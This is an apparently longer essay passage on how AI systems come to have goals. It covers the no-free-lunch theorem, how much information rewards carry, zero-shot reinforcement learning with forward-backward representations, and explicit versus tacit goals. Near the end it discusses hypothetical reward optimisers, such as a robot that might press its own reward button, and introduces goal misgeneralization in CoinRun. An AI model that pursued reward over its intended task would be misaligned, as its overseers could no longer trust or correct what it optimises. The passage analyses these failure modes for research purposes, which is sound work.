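Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that inventing technology or carrying out a plan has almost nothing in common with the situation the theorem describes. In that situation, he explains in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, someone must guess one value of a function after seeing others, when each value was set by a separate roll of the dice. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that a theorem that ruled out machine intelligence would also rule out human brains.

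These replies work against Chollet's claim, but they are about predicting the world. Physics restricts which worlds can exist, but not which of them an agent might value, and the orthogonality thesis is supposed to cover more or less all goals. So it seems fair to average over every way of assigning values to possible worlds. If we do, the theorem applies in full to a searcher that learns its goal only from scores, however orderly the worlds are.

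The answer depends on what the values attach to. Suppose an agent takes two steps and chooses action 0 or 1 at each. Each action earns a reward at its step, and the value of the whole trajectory is the sum:

$$V(a_1a_2)=r_1(a_1)+r_2(a_2)$$

Adding up the values of trajectories 00 and 11 uses each of the four step rewards once. So does adding up the values of 01 and 10. Therefore

$$V(00)+V(11)=V(01)+V(10)$$

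Any three of the values determine the fourth. If 00 earns 3, 01 earns 8 and 10 earns 6, then 11 must earn 11, because 3 + 11 = 8 + 6. Swapping the values of 10 and 11 breaks this equality, since 3 + 6 does not equal 8 + 11. No choice of step rewards could therefore produce the shuffled function, so the set is not closed under permutation.

We have put no restriction on the step rewards. The equation would still hold if we drew all four independently at random, which is about as neutral as an average over goals can be. A searcher can use the equation after only two queries. If 00 earns 3 and 01 earns 8, choosing 1 as the second action earns 5 more than choosing 0, so 11 will earn 5 more than 10 and the searcher should try 11 first.

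The advantage grows quickly with the number of steps. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 trajectories, but 21 well-chosen queries are enough to determine all their values. One query gives the value of a single trajectory, and the other 20 give the effect of changing each action. The reward that counts matching bits is of this kind, so 21 queries were enough there.

If each whole trajectory has its own independent reward, the theorem applies again. If the four totals are drawn separately from the same distribution, the probability of any set of values is the product of four probabilities, which is the same in any order. Shuffling the values among the trajectories therefore doesn't change the probability, as Igel and Toussaint's condition requires. A 3 for 00 and an 8 for 01 would then give no hint whether 10 or 11 is better.

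Between these extremes, the reward for the second action might also depend on the first. If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a total of 2 for trajectory 00 shows that its first action earned 1. Trajectory 01 has the same first action, so it will earn 1.5 on average, while trajectories 10 and 11 will average only 1. Some free lunch therefore remains, because trajectories that begin the same way share part of their reward.

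The objection therefore holds only for unusual goals, under which an agent would value each complete history of the world separately, and two histories that differed in the position of one atom would have unrelated values. A goal about paperclips does not work this way. The usual rewards for language models don't either, although they often arrive only at the end of a long answer. For example, a program that checks the final number in a solution gives the same reward to a vast number of differently worded solutions.

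With the 20-bit target and a yes-or-no reward, every possible goal is easy to state, so a limit on the complexity of goals would not exclude any of them. The set of these goals is also closed under permutation, which is the theorem's condition, so learning them from reward is blind search.

### How much a preference for simplicity helps

Neural networks bring a bias to learning, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this bias suits the problems people actually have. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all possible data sets are too random to compress, while real ones are usually very compressible. To test whether networks favour compressible data, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas built with addition, multiplication and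 integer division, and measured the probability that GPT-3 models assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and larger models favoured simple sequences more strongly.

GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple patterns from its training text. But when Goldblum and colleagues generated ten-digit binary sequences with GPT-2 models whose weights were still random, simple repeating patterns also came up far more often than complicated ones. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with each entry as a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though the images had no real spatial structure.

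These experiments concern prediction from data, which has its own no-free-lunch theorem, and they don't involve a search for reward. The bias probably matters for reward too, because an update that makes an answer more likely in one situation also changes what the network does in others. A network that favours simple functions should tend to extend the rewarded behaviour in some simple way, which helps only if the reward function follows an equally simple pattern.

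Assuming that simpler functions are more likely helps less with search than with prediction. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) replaced the even average over all functions with one that weights each function by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. They proved that some methods then do better than others once the set of candidates is large enough, but that even for the best possible method, the average number of queries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

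The cause is the needle-in-a-haystack function, the same type of function as our yes-or-no reward. Describing one requires only saying that it is a needle function and which string is the needle. For 20-bit strings, that takes about 20 bits plus a constant, whereas an arbitrary yes-or-no function takes about a million bits. A preference for simplicity therefore gives needle functions a fixed share of the total weight, and on those functions every method has to try half the strings on average.

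Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny. They put it at about $2^{-100}$ for a search method that takes 100 bits to describe. With $2^{20}$ candidates, the guaranteed minimum is then far below one query, which places no real limit on the search. With $2^{300}$ candidates, it is about $2^{200}$, or $1.6\times10^{60}$, which is more queries than any search could make. The average can also be huge even when most functions are easy, because a few very hard ones can raise it. The theorem is best taken as a warning that a goal can be simple to describe and still very hard to discover from its scores.

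Wolpert has a more general complaint about replies to the no-free-lunch theorem. Critics often observe that real problems are not spread evenly over all functions, and stop there. Wolpert replies that this by itself shows nothing about which algorithm to use. The probability that an algorithm $\mathcal A$ achieves a performance $\phi$ is

$$P(\phi\mid\mathcal A)=\sum_f P(\phi\mid f,\mathcal A)\,P(f)$$

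where $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting the objective function $f$. The first factor in the sum depends on the algorithm and the second on the world. An algorithm does well if it performs well on the functions that the world makes likely, which Wolpert calls being aligned with $P(f)$. If we compare two algorithms over all possible distributions $P(f)$, they come out even again.

In a variation on the 20-bit target, each string scores one point for every wrong bit, except the target itself, which scores 21. These reward functions are highly structured and don't form a closed set, but their structure misleads a searcher that keeps any change that raises its score. It will nearly always end up at the exact opposite of the target, where it scores 20 and changing any one bit lowers the score. A searcher that moves towards lower scores finds the target easily. Training by reward moves towards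 higher scores, so it needs rewards that lead in the right direction from where the policy starts.

Our two-step derivation should be read the same way. It shows that some methods can beat others when rewards add up over steps. Experiments would have to establish whether policy-gradient training is one of the better methods for the rewards developers use in practice.

### The prior that comes from pretraining

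Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. When reinforcement learning begins, they already give sensible answers much more probability than gibberish, rather than treating all answers as equally likely. Reinforcement learning has to improve on that distribution.

A pretrained model can need far fewer queries, even with a yes-or-no reward. If it gets each bit of our 20-bit target right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it will output the whole string about once in every eight attempts, compared with about once in a million for a model that guesses.

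Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a general result of this sort for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer. Each prompt has one correct response. If the pretrained model gives that response a probability of $\alpha$, the number of reward queries needed for the model to produce it reliably grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. For prompts on which the pretrained model is hardly better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. They also proved that in the worst case no other algorithm can avoid this growth if its only feedback is whether the whole response is correct.

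More informative rewards avoid this limit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also considered a process reward, which shows after each token whether the response is correct so far. The number of queries then grows only in proportion to the length of the response. In the 20-bit example, the searcher would guess 0 for the first bit, learn whether that is right, and do the same for each remaining bit, finding the whole string in 20 queries.

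An experiment with small language models illustrates the dependence on pretraining. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models from scratch on 9 million text games of their own design, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In some games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed attempt with the key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. When the rules rarely change, the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch tools. The researchers controlled how likely a model was to try switching by varying how often the training games showed it.

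They then applied reinforcement learning with groups of attempts at the same problem. The model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Before training, they calculated the expected number of such groups from the pretrained model alone, and this number predicted the outcome well. A run had about a one in ten chance of learning to switch with 10 expected groups, an even chance with about 35, and about a nine in ten chance with 80.

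None of 90 runs learned the switch when the games showed it in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer in those runs, because it kept rewarding the key. But at 1 in 232, with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the predicted number. So the method could learn the switch, but needed more training when examples were that rare. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 85 million weights, and the threshold of 35 shifted with the training recipe. The dependence on successes will probably carry over to large models better than the exact threshold.

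The runs also showed that rewarding one behaviour can affect others. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in 19 for only some. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. If each trajectory had its own independent reward, a habit learned on eight rules would not help on the ninth.

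### How much information a reward carries

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an upper limit on how much a network can learn from each reward in policy-gradient training. Given the policy and the training history, only the reward that multiplies the update can carry new information about the reward function. Thinking Machines therefore puts the limit at about one bit for each attempt scored as a success or failure. One of its runs on mathematics problems used 320,000 attempts, so it could have absorbed at most 320,000 bits. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the limit is 5.3 million bits.

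An experiment by the company is consistent with this. It used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, training about 3 million additional weights worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion weights of a Llama model.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares pretraining with reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits of information late in pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward, and perhaps a million on long tasks. Reinforcement learning would then provide tens of thousands to millions of times less information per token. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn,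 and that much of what it learns from text is of little use.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, develops that second caveat in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning often improves a language model markedly within a few hundred steps, which is hard to explain if reward provides so little information. Millidge argues that nearly all the information in pretraining concerns the wording of text, whereas every bit of reward concerns success at the task. A few bits of reward are therefore enough when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour. They would not be enough to learn language from scratch, and Millidge thinks earlier systems needed so much practice at Atari games for the same reason, since they learned from reward alone.

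The totals are large compared with what it takes to state a goal. Forty kilobytes (320,000 bits) can hold several thousand words of plain text. But a reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits. The first yes-or-no query about the 20-bit target carries about 0.00002 bits, because the answer is almost certain to be no. The first count of matching bits carries about 3.2 bits.

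Millidge describes a stage before reinforcement learning, called mid-training, in which developers train the model to predict examples similar to the behaviour they want until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. The model learns much of what it needs to know about the goal from those examples, and the rewards only have to make behaviour it already shows more frequent.

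## Networks that are given the reward function as an input

A system that is given the reward function does not have to discover it from scores. Engineers can give the training algorithm the function, which may help it learn faster. They can also use ordinary gradient training to produce a network that takes a description of a reward function as an input and acts on it immediately. An operator can then change the network's goal by changing the description, without changing the weights. Such a network behaves much like the explicit-goal agent.

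### Showing the learner how its reward works

Toro Icarte and colleagues propose exposing a reward function as a reward machine, which divides a task into stages and gives a rule for the reward in each stage. In their main example, a robot must collect coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a stage where nothing earns a reward. When the robot reaches the coffee, the machine moves to a second stage, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and completes the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

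Suppose the robot enters the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner gets 0 and learns only that the office is no use at that stage. A learner that has the reward machine can also work out that the same step would have earned 1 in the second stage, and train on both results. When the robot finds the coffee, it already has some practice at reaching the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the extra results counterfactual experiences.

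They tested the idea on four tasks in this office, with 60 runs per method. Learners with counterfactual experiences soon performed all four tasks optimally, far ahead of the same algorithm without them. The difference was greater for a simulated cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. With counterfactual experiences, it eventually completed 9 laps on average. Without them, it was still no better than random after 30 million steps of training.

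The benefit depends on the task. In another test, the cheetah earned a large reward only for reaching a distant point. Counterfactual experiences helped a little but unreliably, because the cheetah still had to reach that point before any stage gave the reward. Learning a separate policy for each stage worked much better. On the laps task, however, separate policies completed only about 6 laps, because each one made the cheetah run at full speed to its turning point without preparing for the next stage. Both methods also need more computation per step than ordinary learning.

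In these experiments, the training algorithm had access to the reward function and could apply it to situations the robot was not in. The policy received only the current stage of the task as an extra input. If someone changed the reward function to specify a completely new task, the policy would need more training.

### Exploring before anyone sets a goal

An agent that must be ready for any goal could first learn how its environment works. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must find a good policy using only the data it has already collected.

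The algorithm explores using temporary rewards. For each state and time step, it gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs policies chosen at random from this set, records what happens and estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A planner can combine these estimates with any reward function. The algorithm can ignore a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million attempts, since such a state hardly affects the total reward.

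The cost of this generality is surprisingly modest. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ the amount by which the final policy may fall short of the best one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes needed are

$$\underbrace{\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{one reward function set in advance}}\qquad\text{and at least}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{any reward function set afterwards}}$$

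The second figure is larger by a factor of $S$. Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs about $H^3$ times more than this minimum. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs about $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes when the environment follows the same rules at every step and rewards add up to at most 1. This matches the lower bound for that setting up to logarithmic factors.

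The extra factor arises because an agent that may later be given any reward function has to learn the probabilities of all $S$ possible next states for each state and action. With only one reward function, it can average over those next states and needs just one number, the expected future reward.

In an environment with 100 states, preparing for every goal therefore takes roughly 100 times as many episodes as learning one. There are $2^{100}$ (about $1.3\times10^{30}$) ways to label the states as good or bad, so the average number of episodes per goal is negligible. Exploring once takes fewer episodes than training separately for each of several hundred goals. Zhang and colleagues also mention an algorithm for a list of $N$ possible reward functions, and the number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If the list contains every labeling, the natural logarithm of $N$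 is about 69, which again suggests a factor close to the number of states.

But the number of states can be enormous. A room with 20 on-off switches has about a million states, and a robot's joints can be at infinitely many angles. These results also assume that the agent plans from scratch for each new reward function, as the workshop controller does. Researchers train neural networks to handle large environments without planning.

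### Storing where each policy leads

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a network is trained without a task reward, then given a reward function and acts on it immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) explains that this definition rules out further training, explicit planning and heavy computation once the reward function arrives.

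The main methods rest on a simple fact about the value of a policy. If $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less, the value of the action under reward function $r$ is

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

A policy's value is the number of visits it makes to each place, multiplied by the reward there and added up, with later visits counting less. For a fixed policy, the visits depend on the environment and not on the reward. For example, a robot in a hall can go left, through the kitchen and into the garden, where it stays, or right into the study, where it stays. If each step counts half as much as the one before, going left gives 1 visit to the kitchen and ½ + ¼ + … = 1 visit to the garden, while going right gives 2 visits to the study. If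 the reward is 3 in the kitchen, 1 in the garden and 1.5 in the study, going left is worth 4 and going right is worth 3. If the kitchen's reward drops to 0, the values become 1 and 3, and the robot should go right. It can work this out from the visit counts it already has, without any new experience.

The table of visits evaluates one policy, which may not be the best one for the new reward. When the kitchen earns 3, the robot would do better to stay there, for a value of 6. A general agent therefore needs predictions for many policies and a way to pick the right one. A complete table would also be far too large for most environments.

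Successor features reduce the size of the table by describing each state with a short list of numbers, called features, and storing the expected future total of each feature. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) gives the example of states arranged in a ring. If the ring has 12 rooms, numbered 0 to 11, the two features of room $n$ can be its coordinates on a circle, $(\cos 30n^\circ,\sin 30n^\circ)$.

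Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 in room 3 and nothing in the other rooms. The weighted sum of the two features that best approximates this reward has weights (0, 1/6), so only the second feature matters. The robot is in room 1 and can move one room in either direction. If each step again counts half as much as the one before, moving to room 2 and then following the policy for this goal gives a total of 1.82 for the second feature. Moving to room 0 first gives 0.71. Multiplying by 1/6 gives values of 0.30 and 0.12, so the robot moves to room 2. The same two features are enough to reach any of the 12 rooms.

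The weights also allow a rough reconstruction of the reward. The reconstructed values are 0.17 for room 3, 0.14 for rooms 2 and 4, and −0.17 for room 9, on the opposite side of the ring. The original goal was a single room, and the reconstruction spreads the reward over the whole ring but still peaks at that room.

### Forward-backward representations

Successor features work well only if someone has chosen suitable features. In the maze used by Touati and colleagues, a state is a position $(x,y)$. These coordinates describe the state perfectly but fail as features, because a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, not stopping at a chosen point. With forward-backward representations, nobody has to choose the features, because they are learned together with the predictions of future visits.

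The method trains two networks. The backward network $B$ turns a state into a list of $d$ numbers. The forward network $F$ takes the current state, an action and a vector $z$ that identifies a policy, and also produces $d$ numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results should predict future visits:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often the state occurs in the training data. If we put this into the formula for the value of an action, we get

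$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')=F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)B(s)\big]$$

The reward function enters this formula only through the vector $z_r$. The method uses the same vector to identify the policy for that reward. Training and use go as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with a record of states, actions and next states that contains no rewards.
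2. It draws a vector $z$ at random. It then adjusts $F$ and $B$ by gradient descent so that the visits they predict from one moment agree with the next recorded state plus the discounted visits predicted from there.
3. It also trains a policy network, which receives the state and $z$, to choose actions for which $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$ is high. It repeats these steps for a great many vectors.
4. When somebody supplies a reward function, a short calculation multiplies $B(s)$ by $r(s)$ for a sample of states and takes the average. If the goal is to reach one particular state $g$, the vector is simply $B(g)$.
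5. The policy network receives this vector at every step, and its weights stay the same.

If the prediction of visits is exact for every $z$, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward function on states, but in practice the prediction is approximate.

A trained system of this kind comes close to orthogonality at runtime. An operator can replace one vector with another between decisions, just as the workshop owner replaced three numbers. The network also represents its goal, because the vector guides what it does. The complete system also has approximate access, because $B$ and $z$ together yield an estimated reward for any state, even one the robot has never visited. The policy network receives $z$ but does not need to compute that estimate.

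Some methods give the network the reward function more directly. Di Ventura and colleagues describe Functional Reward Encoding, in which a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) reads a list of states with their rewards and compresses it into a vector. A policy then learns to act on these vectors by training on many artificial reward functions, some from randomly generated neural networks.

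### How well it works

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks, which included reaching points in a maze and making simulated two-legged and four-legged bodies walk, run or jump. For most tasks, they revealed the goal by giving the system the rewards of 10,000 states, which it condensed into a vector of 50 numbers. Their reference was TD3, a conventional algorithm trained separately for each task on the same records with the rewards added. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% on the best of three sets of records. The best version of successor features averaged 74%.

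These were small problems, and later work found weaknesses in the method. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that trained networks predicted many negative visit counts, which are impossible. They blame networks that are too simple and actions that are missing from the records. During training, the policy may choose an action that isn't in the records, and the networks can overestimate its value because no data corrects them. Their version, BREEZE, keeps the policy close to recorded actions and uses more expressive networks. It gave the best or nearly the best results on two standard benchmarks, whereas simply enlarging the original networks did not help.

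In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward movement from a set of maze records and asked for policies that reached two different places. Standard forward-backward training overvalued the missing movements, and its policies reached neither place. Policies from a cautious version, which lowers the value of untried actions, reached both. The records therefore contained enough information for both goals, and the standard method failed because of how it handled the missing movements.

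*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) later applied the approach to a much more complicated body, a simulated human with 23 moving parts. Its model, Meta Motivo, can take a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to imitate, and converts each into the same kind of vector. It performed competitively with methods trained for specific tasks.

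Meta Motivo needed human examples to reach this level. Tirinzoni and colleagues observe that when the vector's length is limited and the records cover too little, plain forward-backward training tends to collapse into a few policies that are bad at the tasks people want. They therefore used a large collection of motion-capture recordings, without task labels, and trained another network to distinguish the simulated body's movements from the recorded ones. The policy learned both to pursue the goal in its vector and to move in ways this network could not distinguish from human movement. This probably makes Meta Motivo worse at goals that call for movements no person would make, so the choice of examples favours some goals over others even though training used no task reward.

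Even a network that accepts any reward function of its inputs can't be given a goal about something those inputs don't describe. *BFM-Zero*, a forward-backward controller for the G1 humanoid robot, has a backward network whose only inputs are the positions and movements of the robot's own joints and body parts. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that an operator therefore can't use a reward to ask the robot to move a cube or open a door, because the position of the cube or door can't be computed from those inputs. *I-BFM* (2026) removes this particular restriction by including objects and contacts in the model, so that the same kind of vector can express rewards for an object's position.

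### Training for every reward at once

Forward-backward training aims to predict future state visits well, in the hope that good policies will follow. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) asked whether a network could instead be trained directly for performance on a random reward function. This requires a prior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions. One of Ollivier's priors is white noise, which makes each state's reward independent of the others and is about as neutral as a prior over state rewards can be.

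Drawing such a reward function at random is impossible in a continuous environment, where it would need infinitely many independent numbers. Ollivier proved that the algorithm can avoid this. Different reward functions can produce the same vector $z$, and they then share a policy. The best policy for the group is the one that is optimal for the group's average reward function. If the vector comes from features $\varphi$ as in successor features, white noise makes that average

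$$r_z(s)=\varphi(s)^{\top}z$$

We used this reconstruction for the ring of rooms. The algorithm can therefore draw vectors instead of reward functions, train each vector's policy on $r_z$, and adjust the features to raise $r_z$ in the states that policy visits. These steps follow the gradient of average performance over all white-noise rewards.

Ollivier's algorithm trains a network to do better than chance on rewards that are independent and have the same distribution. This appears at first to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all search methods perform equally well on average on such rewards.

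Ollivier works through an example that shows why there is no contradiction. The robot can reach any of 100 rooms and stay there, travel time is negligible, and each room's reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the vector has only one entry, the best possible feature is zero everywhere except in two rooms. The system compares the rewards of those two rooms and sends the robot to the better one, which earns 0.56 on average, compared with 0 for a robot that has no information about the reward.

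A searcher that visited any two rooms and settled in the better one would also average 0.56, and the theorem implies that it makes no difference which two it tries. Training has not given the network any way to guess a room's reward from the rewards of others. A searcher has to visit every room to find the best of all 100, which earns about 2.51 on average. A system with the complete reward function and a long enough vector can calculate which room is best and go straight there.

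The theorem does not limit a network that receives the reward function, because such a network has no unobserved rewards to infer. In training, the network learns how to get from one state to another, which is useful for every reward function because the environment stays the same.

Training that is best on average over all possible rewards may not be very good for the goals people actually have. For example, a feature that checks two rooms and ignores the rest is optimal on average, but it would be useless to someone who wanted the robot to go to a third room. Ollivier suggests mixing white noise with other priors, such as one in which only a few states earn any reward, although it is not yet clear how much this would help.

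### What such a network cannot be given

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, only the reward function changes. Each network learns the consequences of actions in one environment, so a vector that makes a simulated body walk is useless for a network trained in a maze. Operators can choose goals freely only within the environment the network was trained in.

A vector with too few numbers also cannot distinguish all reward functions, even in that environment. In the ring of 12 rooms, rooms 3 and 9 have opposite features. If both earn 1, their contributions cancel and the weights are (0, 0), the same as for no reward. The weights then don't direct the robot anywhere, even though the goal is easy to state and achieve. Using 12 features, one for each room, would fix this, but a perfect representation of a continuous environment would need infinitely many. Touati and colleagues note that with $d$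 numbers, exact optimality is guaranteed only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards.

Some goals are not reward functions on states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should choose each of two actions half the time. Any fixed reward for the two actions either favours one or scores both equally, so it never requires an even mixture. Standard forward-backward training may produce only policies that always choose the same action. Bagatella and colleagues train policies that are also rewarded for randomness, and then, once the goal is given, search among the vectors for one that suits it. They proved that, with exact training, this family of policies contains a nearly optimal one for any goal that depends smoothly on how often the agent visits each state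 and takes each action.

Errors about the goal can also occur separately from errors about the world. Jeen added noise to the states that a forward-backward system received. The system misidentified its task when the noise affected only the backward network, and it misidentified its situation when the noise affected only the forward network and the policy.

Finally, the operator has to specify the reward function completely. Ollivier shows that each policy is optimal for a single reward function, $r_z$, and does not account for uncertainty about what the operator meant. If the robot can reach the state with the highest estimated reward, it goes straight there and stays. This is best only if the operator gave the right reward function and nobody will correct it later. When the reward is uncertain, Ollivier suggests methods that keep learning from rewards as they arrive, but these bring back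 some of the querying that the vector was supposed to replace.

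## What a trained network holds of its goal

A network trained by reward in the ordinary way gets no description of its goal, so whatever it has learned about the goal is in its weights. The weights could encode only habits that earned reward, or something like the workshop controller's goal function and planner.

### Habits and search

Suppose a robot delivers letters in a building with 100 junctions and always has to reach the post room. One network might store a direction for each junction, such as turning left at junction 12. This is an amortised policy, which stores the results of optimisation for one goal and does not plan each decision afresh. Another network might store a map and the location of the post room, and compute a route whenever the robot sets off. As long as the building stays the same, the robot takes the same routes with either network.

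If the post room moves, the second robot needs only a new location, while the first may need 100 new directions. If someone locks a door, the second robot can search its map for another route, but the first keeps driving up to the door. The second robot's network represents its goal, because its stored location for the post room guides its route. The first robot's network has 100 directions that lead to the post room but no state that represents it.

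Flexible behaviour is evidence of search but not proof, because an amortised policy trained in many buildings with locked doors could also learn to turn back and try the next corridor. A network can also combine search with an amortised policy, using habits in familiar situations and some search in the rest.

### The chess program that wants its queen out

People often attribute goals to systems that have no internal state representing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes a well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a designer of chess programs said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The program contained no statement of this aim, but the description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board.

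A goal is explicit if the system represents it, and tacit if the system reliably acts as though it had the goal without representing it. Dennett was objecting to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. The usual reply is that Fodor's theory requires explicit symbols only for the data a system reasons about. The rules the system follows can be tacit, and in any computer some of them have to be.

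Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, works out several ways in which the queen could come out early without an explicit goal:

- The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon.
- It might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit by drawing out the queen. Cummins remarks that the goal is then really the opponent's.
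- It might contain an instruction to move the queen early. The program would carry out the instruction without being able to reason about it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

Against weak opponents, a program with poor tactics for the centre would probably keep its queen at home, while a program instructed to bring its queen out would still do so. A system's tacit goal can therefore depend on its surroundings as well as on the system itself. It can also be hard to change. A programmer could delete the instruction in one step, but would have to revise the scoring or the tactics in the other two programs, which would affect many other moves.

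### Does reward become the goal?

In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, but those computations need not have anything to do with reward. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning agents as maximising reward, which suggests that reward is a trained agent's goal. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this confuses the effect of reward during training with the goal of the resulting network.

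Suppose a developer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that precede it, which are about rubbish and bins. On Turner's account, even if the robot later discovered that pressing the button updates its network, it would have no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a computation aimed at doing so. If the robot cared about clearing rubbish, it would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could make the robot care only about buttons.

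Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition is about the agent's choices, so an agent could be a tacit reward optimiser.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Likewise, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people try to have as many as possible.

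Another objection is based on theorems that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, but a robot that did this would soon destroy itself. An agent that doesn't try everything may never learn to seek some rewards, just as someone who never tries a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

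Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. Critics reply that even such a method can train a network that runs a model-based, reward-directed process of its own. In a hypothetical task with two slot machines, the left one pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the rates occasionally swap. A network with no inputs learns to choose the left machine every time. After a swap, it keeps choosing the left machine until further training slowly undoes the habit.

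A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can receive its earlier choices and rewards as inputs. If the same algorithm trains it through many swaps, it can learn to switch machines after a run of failures while its weights stay fixed. A good statistician would also switch. Suppose the statistician starts with a 1% probability that the machines have swapped, and each failure on the left machine is four times as likely if they have. Three failures in a row raise the probability to 39%, and a fourth raises it to 72%, making the right machine the better choice.

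The example shows that we can't infer what a trained network does from how its training algorithm works alone. But it doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because winning money is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. A simple habit of switching after four failures would also produce much the same choices as the statistician's calculation.

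Turner's argument therefore shows that training a network with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, but it doesn't rule out that some networks come to want it. In 2025, Turner accepted that language models can already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training might strengthen those thoughts.

### CoinRun

Even when a network does not pursue reward itself, the reward it received in training may be consistent with several other goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration, using the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

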